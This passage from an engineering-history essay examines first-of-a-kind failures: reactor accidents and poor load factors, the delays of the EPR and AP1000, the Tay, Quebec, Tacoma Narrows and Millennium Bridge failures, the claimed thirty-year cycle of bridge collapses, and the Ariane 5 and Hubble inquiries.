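| Fast breeders, to 2010 | 17 | 2 (EBR-I, Fermi 1) |
| Sodium-cooled graphite reactors | 2 | 1 (Sodium Reactor Experiment) |
| Gas-cooled heavy-water power reactors | 4 | 2 (Lucens, Bohunice A1) |
| High-temperature gas reactors | 7 | 0 |
| Total | 30 | 5 |

Bohunice A1, in Czechoslovakia, melted fuel in 1977 after workers left packets of drying agent in a fuel assembly, where they blocked the coolant.

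Five in 30 is 17%, with a 95% interval of 7% to 34%. That is probably too high, since the two smallest families are in the table only because one member of each had an accident. For fast breeders alone, the rate is 2 in 17 (12%), with an interval of 3% to 34%. All five accidents came more than two years after the reactor first went critical, so none was a failed start-up, though Fermi 1 was still working up to full power.

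Thompson and Beckerley also included research and military reactors. They counted nine cores destroyed or seriously damaged by 1964, two of them on purpose. The worst accident for staff was at SL-1, a small army reactor in Idaho, where three operators died in January 1961, almost certainly because someone pulled out a control rod by hand. It was the third recorded accident of that kind. SL-1's designers repeated the flaw because nobody had written up the lesson from the earlier ones.

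### Reactors that seldom ran

A load factor compares the electricity a reactor produced with what it would have produced by running at its rated power all the time, as the IAEA's *Glossary of Terms in PRIS Reports* explains (PRIS is the agency's reactor database):

load factor = energy produced / (rated power × hours in the period)

Several first-of-a-kind reactors have done very badly by this measure:

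| Reactor | Type | Design output (MW) | First power to grid | Lifetime load factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superphénix, France | Sodium-cooled fast | 1,200 | 1986 | Under 7% |
| Monju, Japan | Sodium-cooled fast | 246 | 1995 | None recorded |
| Fort St. Vrain, US | Helium-cooled | 330 | 1976 | 14% |
| HTR-PM, China | Helium-cooled | 200 | 2021 | 29.7% to end of 2025 |
| Phénix, France | Sodium-cooled fast | 233 | 1973 | 40.5% |
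| THTR-300, Germany | Helium-cooled | 296 | 1985 | 41.3% |
| Qinshan 1, China | Pressurised water | 289 | 1991 | 84.3% to end of 2024 |

**Superphénix** was the first commercial-size breeder reactor. At the end of 1986 its main owner, the French utility EDF, announced in *Creys-Malville* (1986) that the plant had shown it could perform as expected and should produce consistently in 1987. In May 1987 a large sodium leak appeared in the tank used for moving fuel. Nobody could repair the tank, and the reactor stayed off for almost two years while engineers devised another way to load fuel and got it approved. In 1990 a faulty compressor let air into the sodium, and then snow brought down the roof of the turbine hall.

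Superphénix also had determined political opponents. Schneider (2009) reports in *Fast Breeder Reactors in France* that a court cancelled its licence in May 1991 and that it did not get a new one until July 1994. But politics explains only part of the poor record. The plant produced 8.2 terawatt-hours in 11 years, about 7% of the roughly 119 it would have produced at full output. Leaving out three years for the licence dispute raises this load factor only to about 9%.

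The plant was improving when the government closed it. It produced almost half its lifetime output in 1996, when it reached 95% availability according to ATOMICA (2000), a Japanese nuclear encyclopaedia. Its load factor, which measures output, was much lower that year, since even half the lifetime total would make it only 38%.

**Monju** is missing from the load factor statistics. The IAEA calculates load factors only from the start of commercial operation, as it notes on its page for *THTR-300*, and World Nuclear Association gives no such date for Monju. The reactor first supplied the grid in August 1995. That December, a thermometer housing broke after vibrating in the flow of sodium, and the sodium leaked out and caught fire. Enerdata's *Japan will rethink its Monju fast breeder reactor project* reports that Monju ran for 205 days before the leak and another 45 in 2010, until refuelling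 equipment fell into the vessel. An average of published load factors would therefore leave out one of the worst performers, just as IPA's start-up averages leave out plants that never reached steady operation.

**Fort St. Vrain**, in Colorado, had a capacity factor (or load factor) of 14%, according to the journalist Matthew Wald. Its core worked much as predicted. *Operational Testing Highlights of Fort St. Vrain* reports that tests at up to 2% power confirmed the core calculations and showed that the helium circulators performed adequately. *Physics Testing at Fort St. Vrain* (Brown, Hackney and colleagues, 1987) describes further checks of the core over its first three fuel cycles.

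But those circulators were the plant's main weakness. Its small predecessor at Peach Bottom, Pennsylvania, had oil-lubricated bearings, and Fort St. Vrain's designers switched to water, which leaked into the helium. Copinger and Moses (2003), in *Fort Saint Vrain Gas Cooled Reactor Operational Experience*, found that the safety analysis had covered large leaks, but that nobody had understood what small ones would do over years. The plant took more than five years from first criticality to commercial operation. It closed in 1989 after inspectors found cracks in the steam generators.

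**HTR-PM** has two helium-cooled reactors that drive one turbine. It entered commercial operation in December 2023 with each reactor producing 200 megawatts of heat instead of the intended 250, according to World Nuclear News' *China's demonstration HTR-PM enters commercial operation*. World Nuclear Association's *Shidao Bay 1* gives load factors of 15.6% for 2024 and 43.8% for 2025, based on a rated output of 150 megawatts of electricity. Based on the design output of 200 megawatts, the two-year average is 22% instead of 29.7%.

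HTR-PM's load factor doesn't show separately how long the plant ran and how much power it produced while running. In 2024 it supplied the grid for 72% of the year, at an average of only about 33 megawatts. In 2025 it ran for 52% of the year, at an average of 127 megawatts. It can evidently get much closer to its intended power than it did at first, but it still stops often. China's nuclear units had an average capacity factor of 93% in 2025, according to World Energy's *PK of Capacity Factors of China's Nuclear Power Units in 2025* (2026).

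### Later units of the same design

None of the four worst performers in the table has an operating twin, so their records can't show how much a second copy would have improved. Comparisons within a family are the next best evidence, and their results are mixed. Phénix, the smaller forerunner of Superphénix, had a cumulative load factor of 61.5% at the end of 1988, according to World Nuclear Association, before unexplained drops in the chain reaction kept it idle for years. French engineers had 12 years of experience with Phénix before they started Superphénix, which was five times as large and did far worse.

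Soviet engineers did better with the BN-600. After a huge sodium fire at the smaller BN-350, they put the BN-600's steam generators in separate bunkers and added a spare, so the plant could keep running during repairs. Cochran and colleagues count 27 sodium leaks at the BN-600 between 1980 and 1997, 14 of which caught fire, but the plant still had a respectable load factor.

Pressurised water reactors, the most common type, have the longest record of improvement. Wald reports that early American ones commonly reached about 60% and now average over 90%. By the time China designed Qinshan 1, its first nuclear power plant, the technology was familiar elsewhere, which probably explains much of the 84.3% in the IAEA's record. New versions can still have problems. France had dozens of such reactors when it built the first of its N4 series, but World Nuclear Association's *Chooz B 1* shows that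 commercial operation began almost four years after first power in 1996. Pipes in the N4's cooling system had cracked where hot and cold water mixed, and EDF had to redesign them.

### Late reactors that work

The EPR and the AP1000 are large pressurised water reactors from France and the United States, with more safety features than earlier models. Their first units in each country ran between five and thirteen years late:

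| Unit | Design | Construction began | Planned start | First power to grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olkiluoto 3, Finland | EPR | 2005 | 2009 | 2022 |
| Flamanville 3, France | EPR | 2007 | 2012 | 2024 |
| Taishan 1, China | EPR | 2009 | 2013 | 2018 |
| Sanmen 1, China | AP1000 | 2009 | 2013 | 2018 |
| Vogtle 3, US | AP1000 | 2013 | 2016 | 2023 |

All five have since reached full power. Flamanville did so only in December 2025, and EDF scheduled a long outage from autumn 2026 to replace the lid of its reactor vessel. Flamanville's cost roughly quadrupled, and the cost of the two Vogtle units more than doubled to over $30 billion.

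Some of the delay came from design errors. The AP1000's main coolant pumps have sealed motors, which removes a possible source of leaks, but nobody had made such pumps that large for a power station. The pumps failed in testing, and redesigning them delayed Sanmen for years. At Olkiluoto, a large pipe vibrated too much during hot tests, so engineers added dampers. In 2009, regulators in Finland, France and Britain objected that the EPR's safety computers were not independent enough of its ordinary controls.

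Other problems arose in factories and on site. Olkiluoto's builders poured foundation concrete that contained too much water. At Flamanville, the steel in the vessel lid contained too much carbon, and contractors' steam-pipe welds did not meet EDF's own specification. A factory in Louisiana delivered Vogtle's prefabricated modules late and with defects. A better reactor designer could not have prevented most of these problems, except perhaps by making the design easier to build.

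Licensing is harder to separate from design. Westinghouse redesigned the AP1000's outer building partly because American regulators had begun to require protection against aircraft crashes, but the regulators also rejected an early version because Westinghouse hadn't shown it was strong enough. Builders in Finland and the United States made all such changes more expensive by starting construction before the detailed design was complete.

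The EPR's design seems to account for only part of the European delays. Taishan's builders started four years after Olkiluoto's and finished four years earlier, though they could learn from the Finnish site's mistakes. At Vogtle, experience with unit 3 also helped with unit 4, which took two and a half months to get from first criticality to commercial operation, compared with nearly five for unit 3.

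### Why safety held up better than output

Designers usually allow more margin for safety than for a power station's output or schedule. Suppose they predict that the hottest fuel in a reactor will run at 1,800°C in coolant at 300°C, and the fuel melts at 2,800°C. If the actual temperature rise is 20% larger than predicted, the fuel reaches 2,100°C and stays solid. But if a pump is 20% too weak and limits the plant to 80% power, the owners lose a fifth of their revenue until they replace it. Schedules are just as vulnerable, since one rejected component can delay work on a whole site.

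Operators can also protect safety by stopping the reactor when they don't understand a fault, as they usually can, but each stop lowers the load factor. Monju's leak released no radioactivity, yet the reactor stayed off for more than 14 years, partly because its operator had hidden video of the damage. BN-600 had many more leaks, but Cochran and colleagues attributed its good output to its operators' willingness to keep running it despite sodium fires. A low load factor can therefore reflect caution as well as bad engineering. Unusual designs also make each stop longer. To repair a sodium-cooled reactor, workers may have to remove the fuel, drain the sodium and flush out the residue, which can take months or years. Admiral Hyman Rickover, who ran the US Navy's reactor programme, complained of such long shutdowns in 1956.

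The margins don't cover everything. Moisture at Fort St. Vrain had mainly cost the owners money, but on 23 June 1984 six pairs of control rods failed to drop into the core when they should have. Copinger and Moses found that moisture had degraded both the rod drives and the reserve shutdown system, the backup for stopping the reactor.

When Chernobyl's fourth reactor exploded in April 1986, Soviet engineers had been running the same basic design for more than a decade. The reactor's control rods had graphite tips, and under rare conditions inserting them briefly strengthened the chain reaction. Soviet specialists had seen the effect in tests in 1983 but had not corrected it. When the operators pressed the shutdown button, the rods made the power surge worse.

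## Case studies: bridges that went beyond earlier practice

As at Chernobyl, evidence of the danger existed before several famous bridge failures but did not change the design. Engineers can test materials, joints and small models, but people are usually already using a finished bridge when it is first exposed to a great storm or dense crowd. Four well-documented failures between 1879 and 2000 show how experienced designers came to leave out something important.

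### The Tay Bridge, 1879

Thomas Bouch's railway bridge across the Tay estuary at Dundee was the longest in the world when it opened in 1878, at about two miles. But none of its individual spans was exceptional, as the engineer Henry Petroski pointed out in *Past and Future Failures* (American Scientist, 2004). Bouch went beyond earlier practice mainly in how lightly he supported them. He had planned brick piers, but early borings had misled him into thinking the riverbed could bear their weight. For most of the crossing he switched to slender cast-iron columns braced with wrought-iron bars, and he spaced the middle piers further apart.

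Bouch assumed a maximum wind pressure of about 10 pounds per square foot, a figure the Astronomer Royal had given him for another bridge. French and American engineers were already designing for 50 or more. The government's railway inspector wanted to watch a train cross in a high wind, but never did.

On 28 December 1879, a gale blew the bridge's highest girders into the river along with a train, killing all of the roughly 75 people aboard. The court of inquiry blamed cross-bracing and fastenings that were too weak for the gale. Petroski notes that the wind pressure may have been about five times what Bouch had assumed. But the court's president also called the bridge "badly designed, badly constructed, and badly maintained". In tests, the cast-iron lugs that held the bracing broke well below their expected load. A maintenance inspector had heard loose bars rattling and wedged them tight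 without telling Bouch.

According to Lewis and Reynolds (2002), in *Forensic engineering*, Bouch argued in his defence that the wind had thrown the train against the girders. They studied enlarged photographs of the wreckage and found many broken lugs, which suggests that passing trains had been shaking the piers and cracking the iron for months. If so, a correct wind figure might not have saved the bridge.

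### The Quebec Bridge, 1907

Bouch lost his commission for a bridge over the Firth of Forth. John Fowler and Benjamin Baker replaced his planned suspension bridge with a steel cantilever, in which arms extending from the piers hold up a middle section. The bridge succeeded, and other engineers copied the design. The Quebec Bridge over the St Lawrence was to have a main span of 1,800 feet, almost 100 feet longer than the Forth's.

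Theodore Cooper, the consulting engineer, lengthened the planned span from 1,600 to 1,800 feet to keep the piers out of the deepest water. In a simple beam, the bending caused by a given weight per foot grows with the square of the span, so the extra length alone increases bending by about 27% (1,800² / 1,600² = 1.27). A longer bridge also needs more steel per foot, but Peter Szlapka, the chief designer, based his calculations on too low a weight, and nobody corrected them until workers had made much of the steel. Cooper then learned that stresses would be about 7% to 10% higher than planned. He accepted the increase, although he had already allowed higher stresses than usual.

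The lower edges of the arms carried the greatest compression. Each was a huge column of parallel steel plates, joined by light lattice bars that were supposed to make the plates act as one. In August 1907, engineers on site measured plates bending out of line, and the bend in one grew from under an inch to more than two inches. They argued about whether the plates had arrived bent. Cooper's representative travelled to New York to consult him, and on 29 August Cooper telegraphed the steel company's office in Pennsylvania, telling it to add no more load. Nobody stopped work at the bridge, and it collapsed that afternoon. Only 11 of the 86 workers on it survived.

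A royal commission blamed errors of judgement by Cooper and Szlapka. It concluded that the error in the weight would have condemned the bridge even if the columns had been sound. Any careful engineer could have found that error by redoing the sums. But the commission also found that nobody yet knew enough about very large steel columns to design such a bridge economically, and that only tests could supply that knowledge. The central section of a much heavier replacement fell during lifting and killed 13 people before the bridge opened in 1917. It has the same 1,800-foot span, still the longest of any cantilever bridge.

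### Tacoma Narrows, 1940

Leon Moisseiff, who designed the Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State, was a leading authority on suspension bridges. He had promoted deflection theory, which accounts for how the weight on a suspension bridge's cables helps steady the deck, so that the deck needs less stiffening. The theory saved millions of dollars in steel on New York's George Washington Bridge, according to The Wilson Quarterly's review of Petroski's *Engineers of Dreams*.

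The George Washington Bridge was wide and extremely heavy. Moisseiff used the same reasoning for the Tacoma Narrows Bridge, which was narrow and light, with a 2,800-foot span, a width of 39 feet and solid side girders only 8 feet deep. He correctly calculated the steady sideways push of the wind but did not consider that wind could make the deck oscillate.

Nineteenth-century engineers knew about this danger. Wind had wrecked several suspension bridges, and John Roebling studied those failures before designing his own bridges, which he steadied with diagonal cables. According to Petroski, later designers came to regard the diagonals as redundant. By the end of the 1930s several slender new bridges were moving in the wind, and engineers couldn't agree on how to steady them. Aircraft designers already had a mathematical theory of wind-driven oscillation, but bridge designers weren't using it.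 The Tacoma deck rippled even during construction. A professor who was testing models of the bridge recommended changes only days before it fell.

On the morning of 7 November 1940, four months after the Tacoma Narrows Bridge opened, its deck rose and fell in waves for several hours. Then a cable fastening slipped at midspan and the deck began to twist about once every five seconds, one half tilting left while the other tilted right. The deck broke up within about an hour, in a wind of 42 miles per hour.

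The cause was torsional flutter, a twisting motion that draws energy from a steady wind. If θ is the angle of twist and θ′ is how fast it is changing, the wind's turning force on the deck is roughly

M = aθ + bθ′

The first part depends only on the angle and acts like a spring. It returns on one half of the swing whatever energy it took on the other. The second part pushes in whichever direction the deck is already turning, provided b is positive, so it adds energy throughout. The deck then moves according to

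Iθ″ + (c − b)θ′ + (K − a)θ = 0

where θ″ is the rate of change of θ′, I is the deck's resistance to being turned, K is its stiffness and c is its natural damping. In still air b is zero and any twist dies away. Once the wind is fast enough for b to exceed c, the slightest twist grows. Making the first twist smaller doesn't help, because the energy gained and the energy lost in each cycle both depend on the square of its size.

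The positive b came from the deck's blunt shape. When the windward edge tilted up, the air broke away from it and formed a swirl of low pressure above the deck, which pulled that edge further up. The swirl then drifted downwind. In a fast wind it passed the middle of the deck at about the time the twist reversed, so it pulled the far edge up as that edge was rising.

Resonance, which many textbooks blame for the collapse, fits the evidence poorly. It occurs when an outside force repeats at a structure's natural frequency, like someone pushing a child on a swing. A steady wind has no rhythm of its own, but swirls form alternately at the top and bottom of a blunt object in its path. For this shape, their frequency is about 0.11U/D, where U is the wind speed and D the object's depth. With a wind of 18.8 metres per second and girders 2.44 metres deep, the swirls would have formed about 0.85 times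 a second, over four times the rate at which the deck twisted. The two rates would have matched in a wind of only 10 miles per hour. Resonance also fades as the wind rises past the matching speed, whereas this kind of flutter gets worse. The swirls may well explain the gentler up-and-down waves that drivers had noticed for months.

The federal inquiry, whose members included the aerodynamicist Theodore von Kármán, found that the design met accepted standards for steady loads and that the deck's extreme flexibility had made the motion possible. The members considered resonance with swirls of air shed by the deck very unlikely to be important, though they didn't yet have a full theory of flutter in bridges. Engineers tested the replacement in a wind tunnel and gave it a wider deck with deep, open trusses.

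### London's Millennium Bridge, 2000

The engineering firm Arup, an architect and a sculptor designed the Millennium Bridge, a footbridge over the Thames, to look as slight as possible. Its cables dip only 2.3 metres over a central span of 144 metres, which is about a sixth of the usual ratio of dip to span, according to two Arup engineers in *Stabilising the London Millennium Bridge* (Ingenia). On 10 June 2000, up to 2,000 people were on the bridge at once, and it swayed sideways so much that many had to hold the railings. *Crowd synchrony on the Millennium Bridge* (Strogatz et al., 2005) reports that the central span moved by up to about 7 centimetres. The owners closed the bridge two days later.

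Arup had checked the effect of footsteps pushing down, and the bridge responded to them as predicted. But people also push slightly left and right as they walk, about once a second in each direction, with roughly a tenth of the downward force. Designers had assumed these sideways pushes would mostly cancel out in a crowd.

During that summer and the following winter, Arup tested walkers on moving platforms and on the bridge itself. They found that the average sideways force from each walker was proportional to the deck's speed, and that it pushed the deck the way it was already going. As with the wind at Tacoma, the walkers reduced the bridge's damping. Dallard, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2001), in *The London Millennium Footbridge*, published the research, which gives a critical number of walkers:

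N = 8πfζM/k

Here f is the natural frequency of the sway, in cycles per second, and M is the effective mass in that motion, in kilograms. The damping ratio ζ is the bridge's damping as a fraction of the minimum that would prevent it from swinging back and forth. k is the force from each walker per unit of deck speed, in newton-seconds per metre.

The bridge's damping coefficient is 4πfζM. A walker at midspan cancels an amount k of this damping, and a walker near the end cancels almost none. If the span sways in the shape of a sine curve, the average is k/2 per walker. The sway therefore starts to grow when Nk/2 exceeds 4πfζM, which means when the number of walkers, N, exceeds 8πfζM/k.

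For the north span, Strogatz and colleagues give f = 1.03, ζ = 0.0075 and M = 113,000. Two Arup engineers, Low and Burnton, in *Footbridge Design for Synchronous Lateral Excitation*, recommend k = 300. The critical number is therefore

N = 8π × 1.03 × 0.0075 × 113,000 / 300 ≈ 73

In Arup's test on that span, though, the sway stayed small until 166 people were walking, and then grew so violently that the engineers stopped the test. Newland, who was independent adviser to the bridge's trust, describes this result in *Vibration of the London Millennium Footbridge*. Low and Burnton observed that sway doesn't always begin as soon as the crowd passes the limit, perhaps because something has to set the deck moving first. Strogatz and colleagues add that sway grows very slowly near the limit, so the testers had added more people before it became obvious. A k of 300 may also be too high for this span,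 since k would have to be about 130 to give a limit of 166. The span can hold about 700 people, so either value of k explains the trouble on opening day.

By the same formula, the north span would need a damping ratio of about 7% for a crowd of 700, nearly ten times what it had. The central span needed over 20% because it swayed more slowly. Arup fitted 37 fluid dampers and more than 50 weights tuned to absorb vibration. When 2,000 people crossed three times at different speeds in January 2002, the movement was typically less than a sixth of the agreed limit.

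### Whether the walkers had to be in step

Arup's engineers thought that people had fallen into step with the bridge because doing so made walking more comfortable, and that this increased the sway. Strogatz and colleagues modelled this idea mathematically, with the bridge's movement gradually bringing each walker's steps into time with it. Their model reproduced the sudden onset of the swaying, but they had chosen one of its main parameters to match the observed critical number of walkers, so that agreement was not an independent test.

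Belykh, Bocian and colleagues (2021), in *Emergence of the London Millennium Bridge instability without synchronisation*, argue that walkers don't need to be in step to make a bridge sway. Suppose two people put a foot down at the same moment, one pushing left and the other equally hard to the right. If the deck then moves left, their legs lean at different angles, which strengthens the leftward push and weakens the rightward one, so together they push the deck further left. Averaged over a crowd, such differences add energy to the sway even if everyone walks at their own pace.

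Belykh and colleagues simulated three kinds of walker, including one that could not change the timing of its steps. With all three, large sway began when the walkers had cancelled the bridge's damping. Walkers that could fall into step did so after the sway began. The researchers also reviewed reports from about 30 bridges and found little evidence that people had matched their steps. A separate estimate from video put at most 20% of the crowd on a Japanese bridge in step. Bristol's Clifton Suspension Bridge swayed at two frequencies at once, neither of which matched the average walking rate.

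The new explanation is now the more convincing one, but it still relies heavily on simulation. Belykh and colleagues set the bridge's damping at 29,251 newton-seconds per metre, compared with about 11,000 in the earlier model, so their critical numbers of pedestrians aren't direct predictions for the north span. It is also unclear how people place their feet on a moving deck, and some ways of balancing would reduce the sway.

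Arup's formula doesn't depend on which explanation is right, because it uses only the measured force. But the explanation affects other designs. Belykh and colleagues warn that a bridge with a frequency of 0.4 cycles per second wouldn't be safe. It would be safe if people had to walk in step with the sway, since hardly anyone walks that slowly.

Other bridges had the same problem before Arup's did. A German footbridge had swayed under 300 to 400 people by 1972, and demonstrators set the Auckland Harbour Bridge swaying in 1975. The Solférino footbridge in Paris closed on its opening day in 1999, even though its builders had tested it with 150 people dancing. Few bridge engineers had heard of the earlier cases. Arup argued that its innovations were not to blame, because any bridge with a low enough sideways frequency could sway in the same way. That is largely true, but Belykh and colleagues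 point out that the shape of Arup's bridge made it unusually flexible sideways and its low mass made it easier to move.

Worldwide publicity didn't prevent the same problem at Brooklyn's Squibb Park Bridge, which opened in 2013, swayed, closed for repairs and was taken down in 2019. Czaplewski and Bocian (2025), in *Structural lateral dynamic stability requirements due to pedestrian loading*, estimate that as few as four walkers could have started the sway, although they had to assume a value for the bridge's damping. They also report that the next European design code is set to include guidance based on pedestrians walking in step.

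### A failure every thirty years?

In his 1977 doctoral thesis, Paul Sibly studied the history of large metal bridges that had collapsed. He and his adviser, Alastair Walker, noticed that the failures came about thirty years apart:

| Year | Bridge | Years since the last | What its designers had stretched |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1847 | Dee, England | | Cast-iron girders with wrought-iron ties |
| 1879 | Tay, Scotland | 32 | Light iron piers |
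| 1907 | Quebec, Canada | 28 | Steel cantilevers |
| 1940 | Tacoma Narrows, US | 33 | Slender suspension decks |
| 1970 | Milford Haven, Wales, and West Gate, Australia | 30 | Steel box girders |

Sibly and Walker suggested that engineers develop a type of bridge cautiously, then extend it as it keeps succeeding. Over time, engineers forget what the original methods assumed, until a bridge behaves in a way those methods don't cover. Thirty years is about one professional generation, so the people who remembered the limits would have retired. Petroski popularised the idea, though Sibly and Walker had allowed that the thirty-year interval might be a coincidence.

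The explanation fits Tacoma well, since designers had dropped Roebling's diagonals without replacing their function. It partly fits the Dee Bridge. According to Petroski, the government inspector disliked that kind of girder but passed the bridge because so many similar ones were standing. The other cases fit less well. The Tay's spans were ordinary and much of its ironwork was poor. Quebec came only 17 years after the Forth Bridge, and Cooper had been working on major bridges since the 1870s. According to Firth's *Learning from history*, box girders were still relatively new in 1970, so their designers had had hardly a generation to forget earlier lessons.

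The regular spacing depends on which failures are counted. If major failures happened at random, once every thirty years on average, the chance of any one gap falling between 28 and 33 years would be about 6%, and the chance of four in a row about 1 in 75,000. But this calculation is only valid if somebody fixed the list of failures before looking at the dates. Sibly chose collapses that he thought came from extending old methods to new situations, and he left out others that arguably qualify. Three of these were bridges that had opened with the longest span in the world and were wrecked by wind in 1854, 1864 and 1889, and the pattern disappears when they are added.

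A forecast is a fairer test because nobody can choose its outcome. In 1993, Petroski predicted that a major cable-stayed bridge would fail catastrophically around 2000, according to the Geophysical Institute's *Bridge into Troubled Waters*. The deck of a cable-stayed bridge hangs from straight cables attached to its towers. No such bridge failed catastrophically, although wind and rain shook the cables on many of them, in one case by up to four feet, and engineers fitted dampers. Petroski then argued that the Solférino and Millennium footbridges had fulfilled the prediction, though neither collapsed and neither was cable-stayed. After an ordinary 1960s truss bridge collapsed in Minneapolis in 2007, he told Discover that the date "might still be in the range".

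A cable-stayed bridge did collapse during construction in Colombia in 2018, but a new footbridge in Miami and an ageing motorway bridge in Genoa also collapsed that year. Some failure will almost always fit the pattern if near-failures count, the type of bridge can change and the date can be off by seven years. Success plausibly makes designers overconfident, but the thirty-year interval probably results from how people chose the cases.

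### The record spans that stood

These cases are good evidence about how designs fail. Bouch, Moisseiff and Arup each had a method that worked for earlier bridges, and each got into trouble because of a force the method underestimated or left out. The structural engineer Joachim Scheer reached a similar conclusion in his survey of bridge failures, finding "hardly any case which could have been prevented by more detailed calculation", according to Happy Pontist's review of *Failed Bridges* (2010). Quebec is at least a partial exception, because correcting the weight would have shown the design was unacceptable.

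These cases can't give a failure rate, because they became case studies by failing. The usual databases don't give one either, because they count collapses of every kind and leave out the bridges that stood. Engineers Ireland's *Why do bridges fail* explains that one American database is also distorted by uneven reporting and by the Midwestern floods of 1993.

Bridges designed to have the longest span in the world make a fairer sample, because their inclusion doesn't depend on what happened to them. Since 1849 there have been 15, counting both attempts at Quebec:

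| Opened | Bridge | Main span (m) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1849 | Wheeling, US | 308 | Wrecked by wind in 1854 |
| 1851 | Queenston–Lewiston, Canada–US | 318 | Wrecked by wind in 1864 |
| 1866 | Cincinnati, US | 322 | Stands |
| 1869 | Niagara–Clifton, Canada–US | 386 | Wrecked by wind in 1889 |
| 1883 | Brooklyn, US | 486 | Stands |
| 1890 | Forth, Scotland | 521 | Stands |
| Never | Quebec, first attempt | 549 | Collapsed during construction in 1907 |
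| 1917 | Quebec, second attempt | 549 | Stands, after losing its central section in 1916 |
| 1929 | Ambassador, US–Canada | 564 | Stands |
| 1931 | George Washington, US | 1,067 | Stands |
| 1937 | Golden Gate, US | 1,280 | Stands |
| 1964 | Verrazzano-Narrows, US | 1,298 | Stands |
| 1981 | Humber, England | 1,410 | Stands |
| 1998 | Akashi Kaikyō, Japan | 1,991 | Stands |
| 2022 | 1915 Çanakkale, Turkey | 2,023 | Stands |

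Of the 15 bridges, only the first Quebec bridge was a total loss before or during its first use (7%, with a 95% interval of 1% to 30%). Wind later wrecked three others, which raises the total to 4 in 15 (27%, interval 11% to 52%). Those three all opened before 1870, and every record span completed since then is still standing. Designers have evidently learned much about wind, though some of the survivors had to be modified. For example, engineers added bracing to the Golden Gate Bridge after a gale twisted its deck in 1951.

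These rates apply only to bridges with record spans. They leave out the Tay, Tacoma and Millennium bridges, which were new in being light, slender or flexible, and nobody keeps a list of record-holders for those qualities. Tacoma fell even though it was shorter than the George Washington Bridge, which nearly doubled the previous record span and stood. A sample of unusually slender bridges might well have a higher failure rate.

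Several of the bridges that survived had large safety margins. Roebling designed Brooklyn's cables to be about six times as strong as necessary, so they were still strong enough after a dishonest contractor supplied defective wire. Baker and Fowler designed the Forth Bridge for a wind pressure of 56 pounds per square foot, more than five times Bouch's figure, and Baker set up wind gauges at the site.

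Extra strength doesn't protect a bridge against every effect, however. During the blackout of August 2003, crowds walked home shoulder to shoulder across the Brooklyn Bridge, which had been open for 120 years. According to Belykh and colleagues, the bridge swayed until people lost their balance and felt seasick.

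## Accident inquiries: which failures a better designer could have prevented

After a serious failure, investigators usually try to work out what broke and why. To judge how much a better designer would have helped, one also has to ask what it would have taken to find the fault beforehand. Failures fall into four groups:

- On file: the team already had the answer in its own data or documents.
- Affordable test: the project could have paid for a test that showed the fault.
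- Full-scale use: only running the finished system in its real conditions could have shown it.
- Chance: the design was sound, but a part or the conditions on the day happened to be unusually bad.

Many failures fit more than one label, so each case below appears under the first one that fits. A good enough designer should catch most faults that are already documented and many that an affordable test would reveal. Faults that appear only in full-scale use, and bad luck, are harder to prevent. A skilled designer can guard against them mainly by adding margins and backups, such as the spare fuel channels that saved the Hanford reactor.

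### The first Ariane 5

Europe's Ariane 5 broke up about half a minute after liftoff on its first flight, on 4 June 1996, although its engines were working normally. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traced the loss to the rocket's two guidance units, which were almost the same as those on the older Ariane 4.

Before launch, a program in each unit works out which way is down and which way is north. On Ariane 4, this alignment program kept running for about 40 seconds after liftoff so that controllers could restart a countdown stopped in its last few seconds without repeating the alignment, which took at least 45 minutes. They had used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different countdown and didn't need the feature, but engineers kept it, presumably because they didn't want to change software that worked.

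One of the alignment program's results grew with the rocket's horizontal speed. The software converted this result from a 64-bit number to a 16-bit integer, which can't exceed 32,767. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed five times as fast as Ariane 4, and the number became too large 37 seconds after engine start, ten seconds before the alignment program would have switched itself off. The backup unit shut down, as its specification required after any software error, and the active unit did the same about a twentieth of a second later. The active unit then sent out diagnostic data, which the main computer processed as flight data. The nozzles swung as far as they could to correct an error that didn't exist, and the rocket turned more than 20 degrees to the airflow and broke up.

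Engineers had already searched the software for calculations that might fail in this way and found seven variables at risk. They protected four and left the other three unprotected to save computing time, believing that each was physically limited or had a large safety margin. The horizontal-speed variable, one of the three, did have such a margin on Ariane 4. The project had Ariane 5's planned trajectory, but the partners had agreed to leave it out of the guidance unit's specification, and the board found no sign that anyone had checked the three variables against it.

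An affordable test would also have exposed the fault. Engineers could have fed an inertial reference unit simulated signals from an Ariane 5 ascent while rotating it on a turntable. They had planned to include real units in simulations of the whole flight, but in 1992 they chose a software model instead, partly because the test signals weren't precise enough. The inquiry board accepted their technical reasons but thought it would have been better to sacrifice some precision and test the real units with the rest of the system. After the accident, a simulation with the real software and the actual trajectory reproduced the failure.

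### Hubble's mirror

NASA launched the Hubble Space Telescope in April 1990 and announced two months later that it couldn't focus properly. It should have gathered 70% of a star's light into a circle 0.1 arcseconds in radius, but that much light was spread over a circle 0.7 arcseconds in radius. The manufacturer, Perkin-Elmer, had polished the main mirror very accurately to the wrong shape.

The opticians who made the Hubble Space Telescope's main mirror had checked its shape with a null corrector, an optical device that makes a correctly curved mirror look like a simple sphere. According to NASA's *The Hubble Space Telescope Optical Systems Failure Report* (1990), a lens in this device was 1.3 millimetres out of place, and the tolerance was a hundredth of a millimetre. To position the lens, technicians bounced light off the end of a measuring rod, through a small hole in a cap. The cap had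 a non-reflecting coating, but some of it had broken away beside the hole, and the light probably bounced off the cap instead. The adjusting screws then could not move the lens far enough, so somebody added spacers.

Two other instruments showed the error. One imitated a perfect mirror, and the opticians saw a distortion whenever they used it to line up their equipment. The other, a null corrector made only of lenses, showed a similar distortion in the finished mirror in 1981. The opticians knew that both were less accurate than the main device, so they blamed the instruments. But the mirror's error was about 0.4 of a wavelength of light, larger than either instrument's margin of error, which was about 0.14 of a wavelength for the first and 0.02 for the second. Rodney's *Hubble Space Telescope SRM&QA Observations and Lessons Learned* quotes outside consultants who concluded that cross-checking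 the devices would have shown "discrepancies too large to ignore".

Some of the staff were deeply worried, but their division worked in isolation and the concern apparently never left it. Late in the project an advisory group urged simple checks for a gross error, but nobody acted on the advice. The programme was late, over budget and in danger of cancellation. An accurate test of the assembled telescope would have cost about as much as its optics, but a crude one would have been enough to reveal the error. NASA could also have compared the mirror with a spare that Eastman Kodak had made and checked by a different method.

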